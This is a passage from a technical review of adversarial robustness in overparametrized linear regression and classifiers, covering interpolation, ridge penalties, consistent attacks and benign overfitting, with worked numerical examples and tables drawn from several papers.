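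An adversary who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move all the weak features toward the wrong label, giving them exactly the distribution of the opposite class. A classifier that relies on their average is then right less than 1 percent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19 percent accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack.

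Ribeiro and Schön adapt the example to regression. The target y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of the d inputs has, given y, the distribution

$$x_j \mid y \;\sim\; N\!\left(\frac{y}{\sqrt d},\, \frac1d\right).$$

(The scale printed in the paper is inconsistent with its results, and the version used here reproduces them.) A predictor with weight $1/\sqrt d$ on every input returns y plus an error of variance 1/d, so its standard risk is 1/d and vanishes as inputs are added. The absolute weights sum to $\sqrt d$, so an attack that changes every input by ε can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. At ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 10,000 inputs lowers the standard risk from 0.01 to 0.0001 and raises the worst-case risk from 1.2 to 100. In the paper's simulations, a minimum-norm fit to a training sample behaves similarly.

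The regression example is less alarming than it looks because the attack is large relative to the inputs. Each input has a variance of 2/d, so with 10,000 inputs a change of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations. The whole attack has a length of 10, while a typical input vector has a length of about 1.4. *Overparametrized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro, 2023) describes the example as mismatched, because it limits the change to each input but scales the budget with the Euclidean length of the whole vector. Each input also has a correlation of 0.71 with the target, so the inputs are not weak predictors.

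Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the original example contains the same mismatch. But the features in that example have a standard deviation of 1 and the attack changes each by 0.06, so the attack is small by either measure.

Low-variance directions do not cause the sensitivity in either version. In the regression example, the direction in which all inputs rise together has variance 1 + 1/d, and every direction orthogonal to it has variance 1/d. The predictor puts all its weight on the first direction. The adversary succeeds by changing the inputs as a real change in the target would, so the sensitivity comes from the target, not the fitting rule.

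### Correlated inputs

To bring low-variance directions back into the population, Ribeiro and Schön let every pair of inputs have the same correlation ρ. This is the thermometer example with d thermometers. One direction, in which all readings rise together, has variance 1 + (d − 1)ρ, and the other d − 1 directions have variance 1 − ρ. For true weights drawn at random with average squared length $r^2$, the limits above γ = 1 become

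$$\mathbb{E}R(\hat w) \to \sigma^2 + r^2(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 \to \frac{r^2}{\gamma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(\gamma-1)(1-\rho)} .$$

The correlation leaves the noise term in the standard risk unchanged but divides the noise term in the squared length by 1 − ρ. With $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ and γ = 10, raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 lowers the standard risk from 2.0 to 1.1, because most of the signal now lies along the one high-variance direction. The squared length rises from 0.21 to 11.2, and the worst-case risk at ε = 1 rises from 3.3 to 18. Adding inputs still shortens the fit, but offsetting the low variance takes far more of them. At ρ = 0.99, the squared length falls to 0.21 only when γ is about 480.

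### Inputs that share a few hidden causes

In all the uncorrelated examples, a sufficiently large training set with γ below 1 gives the lowest standard risk, so one could avoid trouble by using fewer inputs. Hastie and colleagues and Ribeiro and Schön also study a model in which more inputs really do improve the predictions. A small number k of hidden variables z determines the target, and the inputs are noisy measurements of them:

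$$x = Wz + u, \qquad y = \theta^\top z + \xi .$$

The entries of z and u are independent with variance 1, and ξ is the noise in the target. The columns of W are orthogonal, with squared length d/k, so that signal and noise in the inputs stay in proportion as d grows. The input covariance has k directions with variance 1 + d/k and d − k directions with variance 1.

This is again a linear model with true weights $w^* = W\theta/(1+d/k)$. The part of the target that no linear predictor can recover from the inputs has variance

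$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_\xi^2 + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{1+d/k}.$$

Each new input adds information about z, so the second term shrinks. Suppose k = 20, $\sigma_\xi^2 = 0.1$ and θ has length 1. Going from 200 to 2,000 inputs then lowers the unavoidable error from 0.19 to 0.11 and the squared length of the true weights from 0.083 to 0.0098. Hastie and colleagues find that, for natural choices of the parameters, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit falls steadily beyond γ = 1 and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many inputs.

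Ribeiro and Schön simulated attacks on this model with k = 20, $\sigma_\xi^2 = 0.1$, 200 training examples and a budget of 0.1, repeating each experiment ten times. Under Euclidean attack, the worst-case risk fell steadily beyond γ = 1 and ended below its values for γ < 1 for both input scalings. When the attack could change every input, the worst-case risk stayed roughly constant with inputs divided by $\sqrt{\log d}$, but grew in proportion to d with inputs divided by $\sqrt d$, even as the standard risk kept falling.

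The evidence for these attacks on every input comes from simulation. The theorem of Han and Xu does not apply because it requires the variances to stay bounded, and the largest ones here grow with d. The rates are still what one would expect from the true weights alone. For a typical W, the absolute values of $w^*$ add up to about $0.8\sqrt k\,\lVert\theta\rVert$, or 3.6 in this example, regardless of the number of inputs. Dividing the inputs by $\sqrt d$ multiplies that sum by $\sqrt d$, so even a predictor that estimated the true weights perfectly would have a worst-case risk that grows in proportion to d. The growth in the simulations is therefore not evidence that interpolation causes the growing risk.

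## Interpolation without noise

In the previous section's uncorrelated examples, the minimum-norm fit was vulnerable largely because it fitted label noise. Donhauser and colleagues show that fitting the training targets exactly can hurt robustness even without label noise. In their setting, a ridge fit that slightly misses the targets has a lower worst-case risk than the minimum-norm interpolator, but a higher standard risk.

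Their inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated with variance 1, and the targets are $y = x^\top w^*$, where the true weight vector $w^*$ has length 1. They allow only consistent perturbations, which leave the true target unchanged. The true weights therefore have a worst-case risk of zero, and any vulnerability comes from the fit. A predictor that always outputs zero has a worst-case risk of 1. When γ is below 1, least squares recovers $w^*$ exactly from noiseless data, so only the case of γ above 1 is of interest.

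### Where the interpolator goes wrong

Suppose there are two inputs and a single training example, $x = (1, 1)$, and the target equals the first input, so $w^* = (1, 0)$. The training target is 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits it is $(0.5, 0.5)$. This vector gives too little weight to the first input and too much to the second, which is irrelevant. An adversary can therefore change the prediction without changing the target by moving the second input.

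In general, as the previous section showed, the noiseless minimum-norm fit is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs, with squared length 1/γ and a component of 1/γ along $w^*$. The squared error along the truth is therefore $(1 - 1/\gamma)^2$. At right angles to the truth, the fit has squared length

$$\frac1\gamma - \frac1{\gamma^2} = \frac1\gamma\Big(1 - \frac1\gamma\Big).$$

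The two errors add up to $1 - 1/\gamma$, the standard risk. At γ = 2 each is 0.25, as in the example with two inputs. Only the perpendicular part is open to a consistent attack, so the closed form for Gaussian inputs becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = \lVert w^* - w\rVert^2 + \varepsilon^2\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2 + 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert w^* - w\rVert .$$

### The worst-case risk of ridge regression

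Theorem 3.1 of Donhauser and colleagues gives the limit of this risk for ridge regression as d and n grow with their ratio fixed at γ. For any λ above zero,

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w_\lambda) \to \mathcal R_\lambda + \varepsilon^2\mathcal P_\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,\mathcal P_\lambda\mathcal R_\lambda},$$

where

$$\mathcal R_\lambda = \lambda^2 m'(-\lambda) + \sigma^2\gamma\big[m(-\lambda) - \lambda m'(-\lambda)\big], \qquad \mathcal P_\lambda = \mathcal R_\lambda - \lambda^2 m(-\lambda)^2 .$$

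$\mathcal R_\lambda$ is the limit of the excess standard risk, and $\mathcal P_\lambda$ is the limit of $\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2$. The theorem also covers noisy training targets, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The function m comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law:

$$m(-\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}\;-\;(1-\gamma+\lambda)}{2\gamma\lambda}.$$

It is a way of averaging over the sample variances $\hat s$. The value $m(-\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(\hat s+\lambda)$ over all d sample principal directions, including those with zero sample variance, and $m'(-\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(\hat s+\lambda)^2$. Letting λ go to 0 gives the risk of the interpolator. (The paper's appendix states that $m(-\lambda)$ then has a finite limit for γ > 1. In fact it grows like $(1-1/\gamma)/\lambda$, but the theorem is unaffected.)

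Without noise, ridge regression leaves out a fraction $\lambda/(\hat s+\lambda)$ of the true coefficient along a sample direction with variance $\hat s$. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so on average $w^*$ has the same squared component along every sample direction. The error along $w^*$ is therefore the average fraction left out, and the standard risk is the average squared fraction. The perpendicular part $\mathcal P_\lambda$ is the average squared fraction minus the square of the average fraction, which is the variance of the fraction across directions.

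A fit that shrank $w^*$ by the same factor in every direction would have no component perpendicular to $w^*$. The interpolator shrinks $w^*$ as unevenly as possible, because it keeps all of $w^*$ along the n directions that the sample covers and drops the rest. A positive λ makes the shrinkage more even by also shrinking the coefficients along the covered directions.

The table follows from the theorem for γ = 2 and ε = 0.4.

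| λ | Squared error along the truth | Squared error at right angles | Standard risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.143 | 0.553 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |

Near λ = 0, the squared perpendicular error falls exactly as fast as the squared error along the truth rises, so the standard risk is flat there. The worst-case risk falls because the attack gives the perpendicular error more weight. This argument holds for every γ above 1 and every positive ε, so in this model some positive λ always improves on the interpolator. Donhauser and colleagues instead explain the improvement by the perpendicular error falling faster than the error along the truth rises, which is true for small λ if one compares lengths rather than squares and γ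 is above 2.

At γ = 2 the improvement is less than 3 percent, and it comes entirely from shortening the weight vector, since ridge regression makes the direction slightly worse. The angle between the fitted and true weight vectors is 45 degrees for the interpolator and 45.5 degrees for ridge regression at λ = 0.2. Multiplying the interpolator's weights by 0.75 leaves the angle unchanged and lowers the worst-case risk to 0.728, which is better than any ridge penalty achieves. Like the ridge fit, the rescaled predictor does not fit the training targets exactly.

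### How the best penalty depends on γ

Donhauser and colleagues find that the best λ increases with the dimension ratio. They plot the risk at three ratios for ε = 0.4, and the theorem gives the following values.

| γ | Worst-case risk of the interpolator | Best λ | Worst-case risk at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.2 | 0.746 |
| 2.8 | 0.925 | 1.0 | 0.883 |
| 4.5 | 1.039 | 5.4 | 0.969 |

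At γ = 4.5, the interpolator does worse under attack than a predictor that ignores its inputs, even though it was trained on noiseless data. The best ridge fit still does slightly better than that predictor. Once γ exceeds $\pi/(2\varepsilon^2)$, or about 9.8 here, no ridge fit has a worst-case risk below 1, and the best λ is infinite.

The penalty helps much more when the labels are noisy. With noise variance 0.2 and γ = 2, the interpolator's worst-case risk is 1.13, and the best penalty, a λ of about 1.3, lowers it to 0.86. With noisy labels, a positive λ also reduces the standard risk, as Hastie and colleagues showed for uncorrelated inputs.

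In simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with 1,000 training examples, the results closely matched the theorem's predicted limits, both with and without noise. They chose the best λ by computing the risk from the true weights, and they suggest cross-validation for practical use. Without noise, however, cross-validation on ordinary error would favour a λ close to zero, because the standard risk is lowest there. Validation would need to use attacked inputs, and constructing consistent attacks requires knowing the direction of $w^*$.

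### Classifiers and early-stopped networks

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in logistic regression, which fits a linear score and predicts a class from its sign. The labels were noiseless and depended on only one of 8,000 inputs. The adversary could change every input by up to 0.1, and the model was trained on 1,000 attacked examples. With a very small λ, the fit classified all of these examples correctly. Lowering λ well beyond the point where this first happened made both the standard error and the worst-case error considerably higher. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect, and early stopping avoided it.

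A possible flaw in this experiment was that the training attacks were unrestricted. At this budget, they moved about 8 percent of the examples across the true class boundary, which amounts to label noise. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with only consistent perturbations. The worst-case error was about the same, and regularization still helped.

The mechanism must differ from the one in regression, because multiplying a classifier's weights by a positive number does not change its decisions. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty favours sparser weights. An attack on every input does more damage when the ratio of the sum of absolute weights to their Euclidean length is large. A fit with a tiny penalty favours keeping even the hardest training example far from the boundary, which in high dimension it does by spreading weight over many inputs. With a larger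 penalty, the average example matters more, and the fit can concentrate weight on the one input that determines the label. In their simulations, this ratio rose and fell with the worst-case error.

Ridge regularization barely helped the classifiers under Euclidean attacks. This fits the regression result, where ridge helped by shortening the weights rather than by improving their direction.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately flipped some of the training labels. A moderate number of wrong labels lowered the worst-case error of the unpenalized fit, because it could no longer fit the attacked examples perfectly. They do not recommend this as a defence, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

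They also trained neural networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten ones from threes. To remove ambiguous images, they trained three networks of different widths and discarded every image that took any of them more than 100 passes through the data to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images. Accuracy under attack was markedly higher at the best stopping time than at the end of training. This comparison somewhat favors early stopping, because the best stopping time was chosen by accuracy on the test data. Discarding hard images removes most of the noise, but perhaps not all of it.

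### Why noiseless interpolators are "always robust"

Hao and Zhang seem to contradict these results because they mean something different by robustness than Donhauser and colleagues do. They remark that an interpolator of noiseless data is a projection of the true weights and is therefore "always robust to adversarial attacks". Donhauser and colleagues analyse the same projection.

Hao and Zhang ask whether the worst-case risk can explode, as it can under noise. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so $\lVert\hat w_0\rVert \le \lVert w^*\rVert$, and the general bound from the introduction gives

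$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w_0) \le 2\big(R(\hat w_0) + \varepsilon^2\lVert w^*\rVert^2\big).$$

This holds for any input covariance, including one with many low-variance directions. If the true coefficient vector has bounded length, the attack term is also bounded.

Consistent attacks satisfy a tighter bound: they can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w^*\rVert/2$. If the projection keeps a share c of the squared length of $w^*$, the part of the projection perpendicular to $w^*$ has squared length $c(1-c)\lVert w^*\rVert^2$, which is largest at c = 1/2. The example with γ = 2 attains this maximum.

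Donhauser and colleagues show that the interpolator does not have the lowest possible worst-case risk, which is consistent with both bounds. Hao and Zhang describe this effect as mild and comparable to the sensitivity of the target itself. The small improvements in the noiseless tables support that description.

Nonlinear interpolators show a similar contrast. Peng and Yang derive a lower bound on the worst-case risk of any method that interpolates a smooth function observed with noise. Interpolation adds one term to this bound. The term depends on the largest label errors among the training points within the adversary's reach, and it vanishes as the noise goes to zero. Because the bound concerns how fast the risk can fall with more data, it is compatible with Donhauser and colleagues' finding that interpolation raises the risk by a few percent.

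### When a consistent attack can flip a classifier

Donhauser and colleagues' regression results are for inputs that vary equally in all directions. Vilucchio and colleagues study linear classifiers and allow unequal variances, so they can test whether the direction of the perpendicular part of the weights matters.

Suppose a classifier reports the sign of $w^\top x$. A consistent perturbation δ is orthogonal to $w^*$, so it changes the score by $w_\perp^\top\delta$, which is at most $\varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert$ in absolute value. To flip the sign, the change must be at least as large as the score and opposite to it. A consistent attack on x therefore exists exactly when

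$$\varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert \ge |w^\top x| .$$

The vulnerable inputs form a slab around the classifier's boundary. Its half-width is $\varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, which is ε times the sine of the angle between the fitted and the true weights. If another norm limits the attack, the dual-norm distance from w to the line through $w^*$ replaces $\lVert w_\perp\rVert$. Whether a given input is vulnerable does not depend on the input distribution, which only determines how many inputs fall in the slab.

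In high dimension, the slab can contain nearly all inputs. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, a classifier at 60 degrees to the truth, and a budget of 0.1, the formula quoted in the introduction gives a 61 percent probability that a consistent attack exists in 100 dimensions, and 99 percent in 1,000. The probability rises because the score of a typical input shrinks relative to $\lVert w\rVert$ as the dimension grows, but the shift available to the adversary does not.

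More data can reduce the angle, but not to zero. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that when the true weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimator stays misaligned with them at any fixed ratio of examples to inputs. The labels in their setting are only signs, which carry less information than the exact targets that let least squares recover $w^*$.

### Errors in high-variance and low-variance directions

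To see how the covariance matters, Vilucchio and colleagues make the i-th eigenvalue proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a larger β means faster decay, and scale the eigenvalues to sum to d. The true weights lie along the first principal direction. The experiment compares two classifiers whose weight vectors have equal length and are both at 60 degrees to the true weights. In one, the component perpendicular to the true weights is spread evenly over the next ten directions, which have high variance. In the other, it is spread over all the remaining ones. The attack budget is 1.

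They drew 10,000 inputs for each setting, with 16, 128 or 1,024 dimensions, and counted how many classifications an adversary could flip. The counts agreed with the formula in the introduction, which predicts that the classifier whose errors lie in low-variance directions is more vulnerable. The table gives the formula's values for 128 dimensions and the two classifiers' ordinary error rates for noiseless labels, which follow from the same Gaussian model.

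| β | Ordinary errors, high-variance | Ordinary errors, low-variance | Open to attack, high-variance | Open to attack, low-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| 1 | 21% | 8% | 22% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 1% | 14% | 16% |

At β = 1, the classifier whose errors lie in low-variance directions makes fewer than half as many mistakes on unperturbed inputs as the other classifier, but an adversary can flip its answer on more inputs. Choosing between them by test accuracy would therefore select the more vulnerable one.

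The difference in vulnerability is moderate, and it narrows when the eigenvalues decay very fast, because both classifiers then get nearly all the variation in their scores from the first direction, where they are identical. The formula given by Vilucchio and colleagues shows the gap shrinking on a log-odds scale too, although they describe it as constant on that scale. The two classifiers in the experiment were constructed by hand, so the experiment does not show that any fitting rule would produce the vulnerable one.

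### Adding features to a classifier

Vilucchio and colleagues also trained classifiers on noisy measurements of hidden variables, much like the model with hidden causes in the previous section. The adversary perturbs the hidden variables, and they trained on attacked inputs, tuning the penalty and the training budget for the best result. Their consistent robust error rate counts every input that the classifier gets wrong under the best consistent attack, including those it got wrong before the attack. Their consistent boundary error rate counts only correct answers that the attack overturns.

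As the number of features grew over the plotted range, the robust error fell while the boundary error stayed level or rose slightly. The classifiers made fewer ordinary mistakes, but an adversary could turn at least as many of their correct answers into wrong ones. A small neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same pattern. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, the boundary error also rose with the number of features, but the robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data.

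The theory predicts that both trends reverse when there are extremely many features per training example. The classifier's accuracy on unperturbed inputs then falls toward chance, which leaves fewer correct answers for an adversary to overturn.

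## Noise spread over many low-variance directions

Interpolation raises a linear fit's worst-case risk only slightly when the training targets are exact. Label noise can raise it much more, even when the fit predicts on ordinary inputs almost as well as the true weights.

Large neural networks can fit partly random labels exactly and still predict fairly well, which cast doubt on the long-standing textbook view that a perfect fit to noisy data leads to bad predictions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a minimum-norm linear fit can do the same. The paper calls overfitting benign if the fit interpolates noisy targets and its excess standard risk still goes to zero as n grows. This happens when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and many low-variance directions absorb the noise. Hao and Zhang later proved that an adversary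 can exploit the noise in those low-variance directions.

### Storing noise in the tail

Suppose one strong direction has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. The tail consists of p further directions, where p is much larger than n. Each has variance T/p, for a total of T, and a true coefficient of zero.

Let $t_j$ be the tail part of the j-th training input. Its squared length is close to T, but the tail parts of two different inputs are almost orthogonal, as random vectors in very many dimensions usually are. The tail part therefore identifies its example much as a serial number would. If $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the strong and the tail coordinates of the training inputs, then

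$$XX^\top = X_sX_s^\top + X_tX_t^\top \approx X_sX_s^\top + T\,I .$$

The minimum-norm fit is $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. Under this approximation, its coefficient on the strong direction equals that of a ridge regression on that direction alone, with penalty T/n. The tail acts as a built-in ridge penalty, an effect that *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) calls "self-induced regularization".

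That regression leaves a residual $r_j$ on each training example, which is mostly label noise. The tail weights make up the difference:

$$w_t \approx \frac1T\sum_j r_j\,t_j .$$

On training example j the tail contributes $t_j^\top w_t \approx r_j$, so the fit is exact. On a fresh input it contributes almost nothing, because the fresh tail is nearly orthogonal to every $t_j$. The squared length of the tail weights is

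$$\lVert w_t\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_j r_j^2\,T \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{T},$$

and since each tail direction has variance T/p, they add only

$$\frac Tp\cdot\frac{n\sigma^2}{T} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{p}$$

to the standard risk. Spreading the same total variance over more directions lowers the standard risk but does not shorten the weights.

With n = 1,000, σ² = 0.1, T = 10 and p = 1,000,000, the noise adds 10 to the squared length of the weight vector and 0.0001 to the standard risk. The built-in penalty is 0.01, which shrinks the strong coefficient to 0.99. This shrinkage and the noise in that coefficient each add another 0.0001 to the standard risk. The total excess of 0.0003 is negligible compared with the label noise of 0.1. But at an attack budget of ε = 0.1, the noise fitted by the weights adds about 0.1 to the worst-case risk, ten times the attack term for the true weights.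 The adversary can shift the prediction by 0.33, compared with 0.10 for the true weights.

In the earlier least-squares example, a single inflated coefficient made the predictor sensitive. Here a typical tail coefficient is about 0.003, so moving an input by 0.1 along one tail direction shifts the prediction by only 0.0003. An adversary can shift the prediction more by moving the input along all the tail directions at once. The best attack changes each tail coordinate by about 0.0001, or 3 percent of its standard deviation, with signs chosen so that the effects add up.

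The formula for $w_t$ gives another way to see the attack. Moving an input by 0.1 toward the tail of one training example typically shifts the prediction by 0.01. Moving it the same distance along the combination of all 1,000 tails, each weighted by its example's residual, shifts the prediction by 0.32. Fresh inputs almost never line up with that combination by chance, so ordinary testing does not reveal this sensitivity.

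### Effective rank

Real tails seldom have equal variances. Bartlett and colleagues therefore measure the size of a tail by two effective ranks. For the directions after the k-th, they are

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}.$$

Neither $r_k$ nor $R_k$ is related to the risk $R(w)$. Both count directions, but give little weight to those with much less variance than the rest. Both equal $p$ for a tail of $p$ equal variances, and both are close to 1 when one variance in the tail is much larger than the sum of the others.

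The tail begins at the critical index $k^*$, the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if $k^*$ is more than a constant fraction of n, the excess standard risk stays at least of order σ². Otherwise the noise adds, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients, and the second is the error from noise fitted along the tail directions. In the worked example, $k^* = 1$ and $R_1 = p$, so each term is 0.0001, as calculated above.

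The signal matters too. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, bound the part of the standard risk that comes from losing signal. With the penalty on the mean squared error, as elsewhere here, and T standing for the total variance after the k-th direction, their bound is, up to constants,

$$\sum_{i>k}s_i(w_i^*)^2 + \Big(\lambda + \frac Tn\Big)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(w_i^*)^2}{s_i}.$$

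The fit loses whatever signal lies in the tail, and the tail's variance adds T/n to the penalty on the strong directions.

Benign overfitting therefore needs a tail with many directions of comparable variance whose total variance is small relative to n. These requirements are in tension. For a fixed, infinite spectrum of the form $s_i = i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, when the sum of the variances is only just finite. Overfitting can be benign for many more spectra if the dimension is finite and grows with n. For example, suppose the variances fall exponentially and every input also has a little independent noise of equal variance. Overfitting is then benign exactly when the number of inputs grows faster than n and the total added variance is small relative to n, but not exponentially small. Data with many slightly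 noisy measurements can meet these conditions.

### Hao and Zhang's first theorem

Hao and Zhang generalize the calculation to such spectra. Let $\bar R(w)$ and $\bar R_\varepsilon(w)$ be the standard and worst-case risk without label noise, and let $T$ be the total variance in the directions after $k^*$. Assume that $\lVert w^*\rVert$ is finite and that the noise is independent of the inputs. The risks are averages over random signs of the true coefficients.

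Their Theorem 1 assumes the benign setting, in which both terms of the noise cost and both parts of the signal loss go to zero. It also assumes that the noise variance is large compared with T/n:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T/n}\to\infty .$$

Then, for any Euclidean budget ε above zero, as n grows,

$$\bar R(\hat w_0)\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\bar R_\varepsilon(\hat w_0)}{\varepsilon^2}\to\infty$$

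in probability. The fit becomes perfectly accurate and unboundedly sensitive at the same time.

The noise condition requires nσ²/T, the squared length derived above, to grow without limit. A constant σ² is nearly enough to guarantee this, because recovering signal from directions of bounded variance requires the built-in penalty T/n to vanish, and the squared length of the stored noise is σ² divided by that penalty. In the worked example with p = n², going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the stored noise's contribution to standard risk from 0.0001 to 0.000001 but raises the squared length from 10 to 1,000. If σ² vanishes as fast as T/n, the length stays bounded, as it does without noise.

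Hao and Zhang prove a lower bound on the length. A matching upper bound of about $\lVert w^*\rVert + \sigma\sqrt{n/T}$ follows from *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) when the tail has a large effective rank. Hao and Zhang also prove a version of the theorem for a linearized two-layer network.

Choosing a different linear interpolator does not help against Euclidean attacks, because the minimum-norm interpolator already has the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends benign overfitting to interpolators that minimize other norms and to inputs that need not be Gaussian. Those interpolators can be just as accurate, but a Euclidean attack of the same size can shift their predictions at least as far.

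### Ridge regression in the worked example

An explicit penalty λ adds to the built-in one, so the total becomes λ + T/n. The tail then reproduces only a share T/(T + nλ) of each residual, and the squared length of the stored noise falls to

$$\frac{T\,n\sigma^2}{(T+n\lambda)^2}.$$

For λ = 0.09, the tail reproduces a tenth of each residual, which cuts the squared length from 10 to about 0.1. The total penalty on the strong direction is 0.1, so the fit shrinks the coefficient there by 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. The squared bias is 0.8 percent of that direction's signal.

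The table gives the risks for Gaussian inputs at ε = 0.1, without label noise. The squared length includes the strong coefficient.

| λ | Squared length of the weights | Excess standard risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 0.0003 | 0.119 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.042 |
| 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.0024 | 0.024 |
| 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.0083 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| True weights | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |

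The best penalty is near 0.04, which lowers the worst-case risk to a fifth of the interpolator's. It multiplies the excess standard risk by eight, but only to 2 percent of the label noise. A penalty of 0.01 changes the standard risk relatively little and still removes most of the vulnerability.

Tsigler and Bartlett found that after a sharp drop in the spectrum, a negative λ can lower the standard risk by canceling part of the built-in penalty. Under attack, however, the harm outweighs this gain. With 100 million tail directions in the example, λ = −0.005 would lower the excess standard risk from about 0.0002 to 0.00013 but quadruple the squared length of the stored noise, from 10 to 40.

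### What the second theorem rules out

Hao and Zhang nevertheless write that for ridge regression the two risks "cannot be simultaneously small" under any choice of λ. Their Theorem 2 is more limited. It assumes the benign setting, the same noise condition and a further trade-off condition. Then for every λ > 0 and ε > 0,

$$\frac{\bar R(\hat w_\lambda)}{\lVert w^*\rVert^2\,\bar R(\hat w_0)} + \frac{\bar R_\varepsilon(\hat w_\lambda)}{\varepsilon^2}\to\infty$$

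in probability. The denominator of the first term contains the standard risk of the ridgeless fit, which itself goes to zero. The sum can therefore diverge while the standard risk of the ridge fit also goes to zero, only more slowly, and its worst-case risk stays bounded. What the theorem excludes is a ridge fit that matches the ridgeless fit's rate of improvement and also has a bounded worst-case risk. (In the paper's own gloss, the first term goes to infinity where the argument needs it to stay bounded.)

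The trade-off condition has three parts. One concerns a "cross effective rank", which combines the variance and the signal that remain after the k-th direction:

$$\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i(w_i^*)^2\;\sum_{i>k}s_i}{\lVert w^*\rVert^2\,s_{k+1}^2}.$$

This quantity must reach $n\sqrt{\max(k^*/n,\;n/R_{k^*})}$ at some index $m$ before $k^*$, so both the variances and the true coefficients must decay slowly. A penalty far above the tail's variances must also lose far more signal than one at their level.

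The last part limits the noise:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i>m}\frac{s_i}{s_m^2}\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i\le m}\frac{1}{s_i}\to 0 .$$

The same two sums appear in Hao and Zhang's lower bound on the squared length that noise adds at a penalty of $\lambda = s_m$, so the condition makes that bound vanish at a penalty the theorem covers. This suggests that a ridge fit with that penalty can be robust but improve more slowly.

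One of their example spectra confirms this. The variances, true coefficients and noise are

$$s_i = i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}, \qquad (w_i^*)^2 = \frac{1}{i\log^2(i+1)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = n^{-1/4}.$$

The variances fall smoothly, with no gap between the strong directions and the tail. The critical index and the tail's total variance are both about $\sqrt n$, so the built-in penalty is about $n^{-1/2}$. Without an explicit penalty, the squared length of the stored noise grows at least as fast as $n^{1/4}$, while the standard risk falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$.

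With $\lambda = n^{-1/3}$, the squared length that noise adds is at most $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i/(n\lambda^2)$, which goes to zero at a rate of about $n^{-1/12}$. The standard risk falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$. In the limit, the worst-case risk is no larger than that of the true weights. Theorem 2 still holds, because the ratio of the two standard risks grows as $n^{1/6}$.

With a million examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the interpolator would have a standard risk of 0.001 and stored noise of squared length 32. The ridge fit would have a standard risk of 0.01 and stored noise of squared length 0.3. Whether the ridge fit's higher standard risk is a serious loss depends on the application, but both of its risks are small.

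### A sharp drop or a slow decay

The worked example does not meet the trade-off condition. Its cross effective rank before the strong direction is 11, but the condition requires 32. After the strong direction the rank is zero, because the tail contains no signal. If n grows while T and σ² stay fixed and p = n², a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the stored noise bounded. The squared bias is then of order 1/n, the same order as the noise in any estimate of the strong coefficient. Ridge regression therefore keeps both the accuracy rate and the robustness.

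This works because no signal lies between the strong variance of 1 and the tail variance of 0.00001, so the penalty can rise well above the built-in 0.01 and remain far below 1. In a slowly decaying spectrum, every increase in λ suppresses more directions that carry signal. If the example had another direction with variance 0.05 and a true coefficient of 1, the interpolator would keep 83 percent of that coefficient, while ridge with λ = 0.09 would keep only 33 percent. The loss along this direction would rise from 0.0014 to 0.022, a larger increase than along the strong direction.

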